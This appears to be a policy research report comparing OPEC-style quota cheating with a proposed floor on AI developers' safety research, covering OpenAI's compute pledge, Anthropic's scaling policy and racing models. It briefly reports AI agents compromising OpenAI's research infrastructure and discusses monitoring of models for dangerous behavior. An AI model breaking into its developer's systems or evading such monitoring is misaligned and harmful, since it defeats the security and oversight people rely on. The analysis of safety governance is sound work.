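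Open retaliation looks like a reliable warning sign, but the evidence that it causes breakups is weak. The study also provides little evidence about threats, because almost every cartel in the sample could threaten to retaliate, which left Levenstein and Suslow without a comparison group. They would also have recorded a cartel whose threats worked perfectly as one that did not retaliate.

### Do compensation schemes really help?

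Compensation schemes raise a similar problem, because cartels choose whether to adopt one. Members that already trust one another may find it easier to agree on a scheme, and that trust, rather than the scheme, might explain why the cartel lasts. Zhou suspected the opposite, that fragile cartels need a scheme most. If so, simply comparing cartels with and without schemes would make compensation look less useful than it is.

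Zhou tried to get around this with data on 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered since 1980. Some of these cartels both exchanged private sales information and compensated members that had undersold. A simple comparison showed no significant difference between how long these cartels and the others lasted.

Zhou then looked at the number of national languages spoken in the members' home countries. The junior managers who exchange sales figures may not share a language, and cartels with more languages were less likely to use these arrangements. If language affects a cartel's survival only in this way, researchers can use it to separate the effect of the arrangements from the cartel's reasons for choosing them. Under that assumption, Zhou estimated that the arrangements reduced the likelihood of a breakup by a factor of more than seven.

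That is about the size of the effect that Levenstein and Suslow found, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. They used a simple comparison, and the same kind of comparison showed no effect in Zhou's data. Another study of European cartels, by De, found no evidence that compensation affected how long they lasted. Language differences could also shorten a cartel's life in other ways, such as by making trust or negotiation harder. Zhou tried to rule out some of these, but the paper is a preliminary draft.

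The evidence for compensation, which comes from schemes that members carried out, is promising but mixed. The vitamin A producers settled their accounts at the end of each year, whereas OPEC+ let Kazakhstan postpone most of its repayment while its debt grew.

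## What have AI developers promised about safety effort, and did they keep to it?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appears to have come closer than any other AI developer to promising a minimum level of safety effort. On July 5, 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment.

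The team lasted ten months. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned by May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

By their account, the pledge had little effect on how OpenAI divided up its chips. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was always far below the promised level. When researchers asked for more between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

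Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing shares in the company if they spoke openly. But Leike wrote publicly after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the anonymous sources aren't the only evidence of a shortage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

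### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total doubled every year, giving it 100 units in the first year of the pledge and 800 in the fourth. (The growth rate is invented.) The table shows how many units safety would get under each interpretation, compared with a floor of 20 percent of the company's compute each year.

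| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |
| A true 20% floor | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

OpenAI tied the pledge to the compute it had already secured, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company grew. Even on the most generous interpretation, safety would get only 2.5 percent of the company's total compute by the fourth year. A safety floor set as a share of compute would grow with the developer, but this pledge was closer to a fixed amount, like an oil quota that sets a minimum instead of a maximum.

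The third interpretation would also make it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent refers to the 2023 amount, then in its first year the team received about what that interpretation required. OpenAI could still deliver the rest by July 2027, though to other teams. Kazakhstan's repayment plans in OPEC+ had the same weakness, since they put most of the cuts in the final months.

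### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked what the company was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, or what percentage it was dedicating if it did not plan to meet that figure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the commitment over multiple years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

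The 2023 announcement partly supports that answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it dedicated the compute to one problem, aligning superintelligent AI (making it follow human intentions), and described the new team's work as an addition to existing safety work on models like ChatGPT. If the existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI has to add less new work. For example, if that work already used compute equal to 8 percent of the 2023 amount, OpenAI would have met two-fifths of its promise on the day it was made.

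OpenAI probably broke the pledge as the Superalignment team understood it. Outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the pledge as the company later explained it, because the four years have not ended and OpenAI has not said how much compute it has counted so far. Two long posts about its research, from August and September 2026, give no figure for progress toward the 20 percent.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

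Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards were not good enough, rather than to do a certain amount of safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy, first issued in September 2023, as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need better ways to block dangerous requests and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic says this system made it develop stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025.

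On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer included the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
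- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protecting a model from the most capable governments' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, report another of the company's reasons. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

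The company could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the pledge openly avoided an agreement that everyone keeps because it requires nothing, but it also removed a deterrent to going ahead without adequate safeguards.

Williams and Freund thought it was important that a developer would have attracted scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, if it had publicly promised to pause and then released a dangerous model. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying the release will provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

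They were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy also contained an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. A later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability levels without equivalent protection. This was in a footnote, and many people had understood the pledge as unconditional. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

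Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause rather than breaking it. By its own account, it did so before reaching the levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep. It also kept its existing safeguards in place. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

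One of the February changes concerns models that can do AI research. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. At that point, the policy only recommends that the industry make such a case.

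### Goals in place of commitments

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects on information security and finishing an internal report on data retention.

Those were real steps, but a list of goals can reveal little about effort, since a company can launch a project with three people or with 30. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, whatever its competitors did. They thought this would cost relatively little and make the company noticeably more accountable. Such a commitment would also be much closer to a safety floor than anything in the 2026 policy they describe.

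### Slowing down if rivals do

Anthropic now promises some safeguards unconditionally and treats stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt the stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

The old policy was also conditional, but under it Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and may raise them. The two policies might lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what every developer was doing. When nobody is sure, Anthropic would normally keep the stronger safeguards under the old policy but doesn't have them under the new one.

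Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to slow down once the other has verifiably done so, both can keep their promises without either slowing down. To end the wait, either one has to slow down first and hope the other follows, or both have to slow down on an agreed date and let someone check.

Anthropic seems to want the second arrangement. In a June 2026 passage quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was ahead, and proposed a verifiable mechanism involving several developers in several countries. These statements don't commit Anthropic to any particular slowdown, and they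 leave open what evidence from a rival would be enough.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but think it should lead Anthropic to push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. OpenAI later took a similar position in public. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A day later, the company said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it was pushing for mandatory national requirements.

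### One developer does pause

A developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for the newest models the company intended to release. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. When it announced these steps on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

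This is some evidence that a developer can pause unilaterally despite competition. But the pause was short, it followed a serious security failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports unusually specific data on where the compute went. On August 7, OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, its most advanced model. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

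OpenAI concluded that compute is flexible and will move to other uses when new controls restrict one. Moving away from Astra may still have reduced the risk, because Astra was the model that worried the company most and some of the work on other models may have been safety research. But a rule that restricts one kind of AI research could leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. To avoid this, a minimum share for safety would have to cover all of a developer's research.

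### What the joint steps of 2026 require

The joint statements of 2026 mostly address the pace of AI development and barely mention how developers should divide their research. The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was signed by employees of AI companies, who can't make commitments for their employers, and Amodei's September essay was only a proposal.

The most concrete result was that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise requires the company to slow down or spend more on safety, and how much the evaluators learn will depend on what they are allowed to see.

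The White House accord of September 29 has more signatories but is also voluntary. It sets no minimum share of research labor that a company must devote to safety, so its outside auditors could find every internal control working properly at a company that devoted 2 percent.

### What developers disclose about research labor

OpenAI's September post is one of the most detailed accounts a developer has given of how it does research. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth of researchers who used the most were each using more than $7,000 worth.

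OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Safety and capabilities research both go through all six, so the data can't show how much of the work was for safety. Anthropic's figure for how much of its AI research Claude leads can't show this either.

At OpenAI's ratio, knowing how many people work on safety would not help much either. If a fifth of a developer's researchers work on safety, safety's share of total labor could be anywhere from 5 percent, if every agent works on capabilities, to 80 percent, if every agent works on safety. This range assumes that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, which is doubtful.

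OpenAI has given one figure that comes closer to showing what share of its effort goes to safety. It says that between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But this covers one kind of experiment on one class of models, during a period when the company had stopped much of its normal work.

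OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring system, which watches AI models for dangerous behavior during training and testing, uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. This figure measures something different from the 2023 pledge. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

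A developer could meet or miss a floor on safety's share of compute depending on whether such monitoring counts as safety research. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research, including 5 for safety studies and 40 for activity that it has to monitor, and the monitoring takes another 8 units. Safety's share is 13 out of 108 units, or 12 percent, if the monitoring counts, and less than 5 percent if it doesn't. The developer could therefore meet a 10 percent floor without doing any more research into how to make AI safe, although the monitoring itself might prevent serious harm.

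### Whether outsiders can check

Public tests of AI models don't help check whether developers kept their promises about safety effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from within the companies. The same is true of how companies divide labor between safety and other research, since a finished model doesn't reveal how many people or agents worked on each.

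The public learned about the Superalignment team's compute from current and former employees. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. It later told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. Leaks might therefore be easier now, but they are a poor substitute for published accounts. Kahn's six sources could say that the team got much less than 20 percent, but not exactly how much.

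Official disclosure has improved, but it mostly concerns risk. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice require or will require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's risk reports cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm and the safeguards against it. Under the February policy, an outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of it. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will largely be assessing itself for now.

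At least one developer, Anthropic, may soon have the records needed for a better check. It aims to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. If embedded evaluators could read those records, they could probably estimate how much of the work was for safety. They would still need a definition of safety research that the company couldn't change on its own.

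## Which causes of quota cheating would reappear under a floor on safety research?

Most causes of oil overproduction would probably reappear under a safety floor, though some would be weaker. Disputes over definitions would probably be worse. No developer has worked under such a floor, so these are inferences from economic models, one laboratory experiment, a few figures that developers have published, and proposals for floors.

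### A lead over rivals instead of extra sales

A developer that did less safety research than the floor required would gain at its rivals' expense, much as an oil exporter does by exceeding its quota. It could move researchers, agents and computing power from safety to capabilities and build better models before its rivals did, while everyone shared the added risk of an accident.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the business of all of them. Each developer therefore counts only a third of the danger it adds and keeps the whole benefit of its speed.

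Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for developers to accept it. The three developers, deciding together, would accept it if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. This measure of total risk equals 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A developer deciding alone would require a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as large. Around nine-tenths of that comes from competition for the prize.

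These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't estimates. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would put half their compute into capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, the ratio falls from 33 to about 7.

The same model suggests that a single breach would gain a developer fairly little. Suppose each of the three developers uses half of its compute for research and must spend at least 20 percent of that half on safety, which leaves 40 percent of its total compute for capabilities. One of them secretly spends the full 50 percent on capabilities. By Gan's formulas, it finishes in 18 months instead of about 19.3. The gain is small because doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute. The developer's chance of winning the prize rises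 from 33.3 to about 35.5 percent, at its rivals' expense. A lead of a full year would raise its chance to 55 percent.

The private gain from a lone breach would reappear under a floor on safety research, since two percentage points of a very large prize may still be tempting. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no developer can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They were arguing for government action, so they had a reason to stress the pressure, but they are also well placed to know about it.

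### Shortage of money and fear of falling behind

Some oil-exporting governments overproduced when their revenue fell, although the statistical evidence for this is mixed. Falling revenue would probably give an AI developer less reason to cheat, because extra capabilities research brings in money only after it has produced a better model and customers have paid for it, whereas extra barrels bring in money within weeks. A developer that urgently needed cash would do better to move compute from research to serving customers. This would still comply with the floor as long as the developer cut safety and capabilities research in proportion.

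A company under financial pressure might cut safety research more than its other work, since safety research earns little revenue. Investors can add to the pressure, because a company about to sell its shares has good reason to show rapid progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, so companies don't always give in to this pressure.

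A developer losing the race has a more direct reason to cheat, because a breach helps it catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

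The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk of a setback was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

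Imitation was a more reliable finding. The odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high when the opponent had just made one. Among OPEC members, imitation is hard to separate from a shared response to the oil market. The experiment had no such market, so imitation is a more likely explanation there.

Distress would therefore partly reappear as a cause of cheating, more through fear of falling behind than through lack of money. Even this is uncertain, because the setback in the experiment hit only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident might hit everyone.

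### A share of what, and measured when?

Oil producers quarrel over baselines because a higher baseline for one member shrinks the others' quotas. A safety floor has no fixed total to divide, so one developer's figures don't change what its rivals have to do. But each developer would still want its own research measured favorably. That would usually mean a smaller official total, which would reduce the safety work it owed, whereas oil producers overstate their capacity.

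In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish how they use their compute. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for programs that check for misuse, and 21 percent for serving customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. The table shows the company's safety share if all "other research" is safety research.

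| Total used as the base | Safety research only | Including misuse checks |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Research, plus misuse checks if they count | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The company could report anything from 4 to 11 percent without changing what it does. Real figures have already caused similar confusion. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute, and AI-driven research about 12 percent. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's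 computing resources went to safety monitoring, possibly by combining the two figures into one range.

The 6 percent covers only the week of July 13 to 20, and a developer's figure could be quite different in another week. A floor would therefore need a measurement period, but a long one would make it easier to put off safety work. A developer with constant total labor could spend 10 percent of it on safety for nine months and 50 percent for the last three, and still average 20 percent for the year. Oil producers with compensation plans have put off their cuts similarly.

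The choice of total also affects where the compute for extra safety work comes from. If the floor is a share of all compute, a developer can meet it by serving fewer customers, without cutting capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this can still help. In its main example, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability.

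A floor might even lead developers to speed up capabilities research. When Gan raised the required safety share in the racing model from 5 to 25 percent of all compute, the three developers raised capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, which left nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still fell, from 75 to 54 percent, but it would have been 4 percent if the developers had also agreed on how much capabilities research to do. The model assigns no value to revenue from customers, so the developers give it up far too easily. Real companies would probably speed up less, but the floor alone wouldn't stop them.

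Developers with different businesses would also want different rules. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 AI laboratories founded over two years, fewer than 35 percent of which had released a commercial product. Suppose an established developer uses half of its compute for customers and half for research, while a new laboratory has no customers and uses all of its compute for research. If both meet a safety floor of 20 percent of all compute by cutting other research, the floor takes up 40 percent of the established developer's research compute and only 20 percent of the new laboratory's. If the floor is instead set at 20 percent of research compute, it takes up the same share at both.

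Disputes over baselines would partly carry over to a floor on safety research, although developers wouldn't be fighting over a fixed total. They would still have plenty of reason to argue about what to count, because the answer would affect which of them gained ground on their competitors.

### Work that serves both purposes

Research that makes AI both safer and more capable would cause disputes over whether it counts toward a safety floor, much as condensate causes disputes over what counts toward OPEC's quotas. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also make it a better product.

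Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research labor and devotes 150 to pure safety work, 100 to dual-purpose work and 750 to pure capabilities work. A 20 percent floor normally requires 200 units of safety work, so whether the developer complies depends on how much of the dual-purpose work the agreement counts as safety work.

| Treatment of dual-purpose work | Safety work counted | Safety share | Result |
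|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as capabilities | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 50 units short |
| Left out of both sides | 150 of 900 | 16.7% | 30 units short |
| Half counts as safety | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | Exactly meets the floor |
| Counts as safety | 250 of 1,000 | 25% | 50 units to spare |

Dean and Larsen prefer the strictest treatment, which counts compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This suits their aim of slowing capabilities down, but it would be an awkward rule for a floor. The developer in the example would get no credit for its 100 units of dual-purpose work, so it would have a reason to replace some of it with pure safety research, even if the dual-purpose work did more to prevent accidents.

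The most lenient treatment has the opposite problem. A developer could meet the floor with 200 units of dual-purpose work and no pure safety research, and would probably choose the projects that most helped its products. It could also relabel ordinary capabilities work. Dean and Larsen consider misclassification one of the most worrying loopholes, partly because it can happen without anyone lying. A research team that wants its project to count as safety can usually find some safety benefit in it.

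Test results wouldn't show whether a company had met the floor. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. It was also hard to predict which benchmarks would do this. The paper recommends reporting how closely new safety benchmarks track general ability. That would help people judge a finished model, but it wouldn't show how many units of labor went into making it safer.

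AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it proposes making companies publish the results and nearly all the code from any compute they count toward safety. A company could still use that compute for capabilities, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best code out of experiments it had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real systems. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details.

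Without publication or something like it, disputes over definitions would carry over fully to a floor on safety research. They would be worse than in oil, because condensate is a measurable physical substance, while dual-purpose research has no natural line separating safety from other work. Publication is a promising answer, although nobody has tried it on this scale.

### Members who don't control production

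Kazakhstan blamed much of its overproduction on foreign companies that run its largest oilfields. Some of the largest AI developers also depend on other companies, because they rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI. But a company that rents chips normally decides what to run on them. A developer that fell below a floor on safety research could hardly blame its cloud provider, because it could move its own researchers and agents to safety work.

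Outside companies would matter more as places where a developer could put work it didn't want counted. AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside company that uses a developer's models to generate training data and sends the data back to the developer. The compute would be counted as serving a customer, even though it helps improve the developer's next model. To prevent this, the group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

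Google and Meta each run an AI laboratory as part of a much larger business, so an agreement would also have to specify whether the laboratory or the whole corporation has signed. If the floor covered only the laboratory, another division could take over some of its capabilities research. Covering the whole corporation would include a lot of computing unrelated to advanced AI, and could start another argument over the total.

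A developer may also not know exactly how much of its own labor goes to safety. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering work at Anthropic at any given time. With that many, a manager could sincerely report a safety share that was off by several percentage points. Better records should fix this, whereas Kazakhstan's difficulty was getting other companies to produce less.

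Lack of control would therefore mostly not cause cheating in an agreement between developers, but it would in one between governments. The United States or China would be promising research that private companies carry out, and either government could blame those companies for a shortfall, as Kazakhstan's government blamed the companies producing its oil.

### Outsiders

Outsiders ended more of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case histories than cheating did. A safety floor would also have many outsiders, and the easiest to measure are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Recent leading open-weight models, such as Kimi and GLM, come from Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too, so not every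 developer of them is a potential outsider.

The true gap may be wider than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But outsiders don't need the best model to win customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

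Outsiders also have room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest was used for other purposes, but a well-funded newcomer could bid for it. The 29 new laboratories in The Economist's count had raised $23 billion between them.

The stricter the floor, the faster outsiders could catch up. In Gan's model, the pace of progress varies with the square root of the compute used for capabilities. A mild floor that cut members' capabilities compute by a fifth would slow their progress by about 11 percent, and outsiders continuing at full speed would need a little over three years to make up four months.

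In AI Futures Project's example, a company could use at most 5 percent of its compute for capabilities. If it had been using 64 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, its progress would slow by about 72 percent, and outsiders would catch up in less than six months. A strict floor would therefore need to cover far more developers than a mild one.

This assumes that outsiders can keep up their pace without help from the leaders, which is doubtful. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow them too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Outsiders in commodity markets did not depend on cartel members in this way. Brazil's tin mines, for example, could expand just as fast when the International Tin Council's members cut their exports.

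The closest commodity case is probably the vitamin B6 cartel, which lost much of its market within two years to foreign outsiders that could already make a good substitute. Oil and tin are less similar because outsiders needed years to find and develop deposits. The vitamin comparison isn't exact, since AI models differ from one another more than vitamin B6 from different factories does. Still, an AI agreement would clearly face the same problem of outsiders, and because open-weight models are close behind, its members would probably have little time to respond.

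### Safety work that developers would do anyway

A cartel member that holds back alone gains only the oil it can sell later. Safety research is different because it can protect a developer from its own accidents. An escaped AI agent can damage the company's systems, drive away customers and bring lawsuits or regulation. Developers would therefore do some safety research without any agreement.

In some conditions they might even slow down without one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader holds back until safety catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern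 can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose the companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both keep capabilities level with safety knowledge, they avoid the risk, but their profits grow by only 5 percent a year. Both are better off holding back if the risk of disaster from racing exceeds roughly 5 percent a year. Even then, one company might gain by racing alone, so a shared preference for a slower pace doesn't guarantee that they will slow down.

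*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the shared catastrophe doesn't restrain the racers because it cancels out of their decisions. This can happen if a developer believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. The developer then faces the same disaster whether it races or waits, so its choice depends only on the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's companies, by contrast, can restrain each other because each expects the other to respond to what it does.

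Which model fits better depends on what developers believe about their rivals, which nobody can observe directly. Fear of an accident probably produces some safety work, but less than the public would want, since a developer doesn't bear all of the harm. That fear also gives a developer a strong reason to stop its agents from breaking into its own systems, but a much weaker one to pay for research that mainly protects other people.

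A floor is easier to keep when developers already want to do some safety work. Under a 20 percent floor, a developer that would devote 12 percent of its research labor to safety anyway has to add only 8 points, so it is less tempted to cheat than one that would choose 3 percent and has to add 17. The advantage disappears if negotiators respond by setting a higher floor, just as the value of oil left in the ground stops discouraging cheating once cartel members account for it when they set quotas.

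The same self-interest makes it harder to tell whether the floor has any effect. Suppose several developers sign a 20 percent floor after a serious accident, and a year later each devotes 22 percent to safety. They all comply, but the accident might have frightened them into doing the same work without an agreement. It is similarly hard to tell whether price wars cause the production cuts that follow them, because low oil prices might have led to those cuts anyway.

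A fairer test would compare the signatories with their own earlier record and with developers that didn't sign. If the signatories had gone from 6 to 22 percent while the others went from 6 to 18, the floor would probably explain only about 4 points of the signatories' 16-point increase. That comparison could still mislead, since the developers most willing to sign might also be the most worried about accidents.

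## Could AI developers detect and answer a breach as oil producers do?

OPEC+ members usually know about a large breach within six weeks, but they struggle to respond to it. AI developers under a safety floor would struggle even to detect a breach, because nobody outside a company can see how it divides its research labor. Outside evaluators began working inside large AI developers in 2026, which gives some evidence of what they could find, but how penalties, repayments and exit clauses would work under a floor can only be inferred.

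### Signs of a breach

Analysts can count oil tankers, and every exporter can take a falling price as a sign that someone may be overselling. The closest equivalent for a safety floor is probably the speed at which a developer's models improve, because a developer that moves labor from safety to capabilities should progress faster than before.

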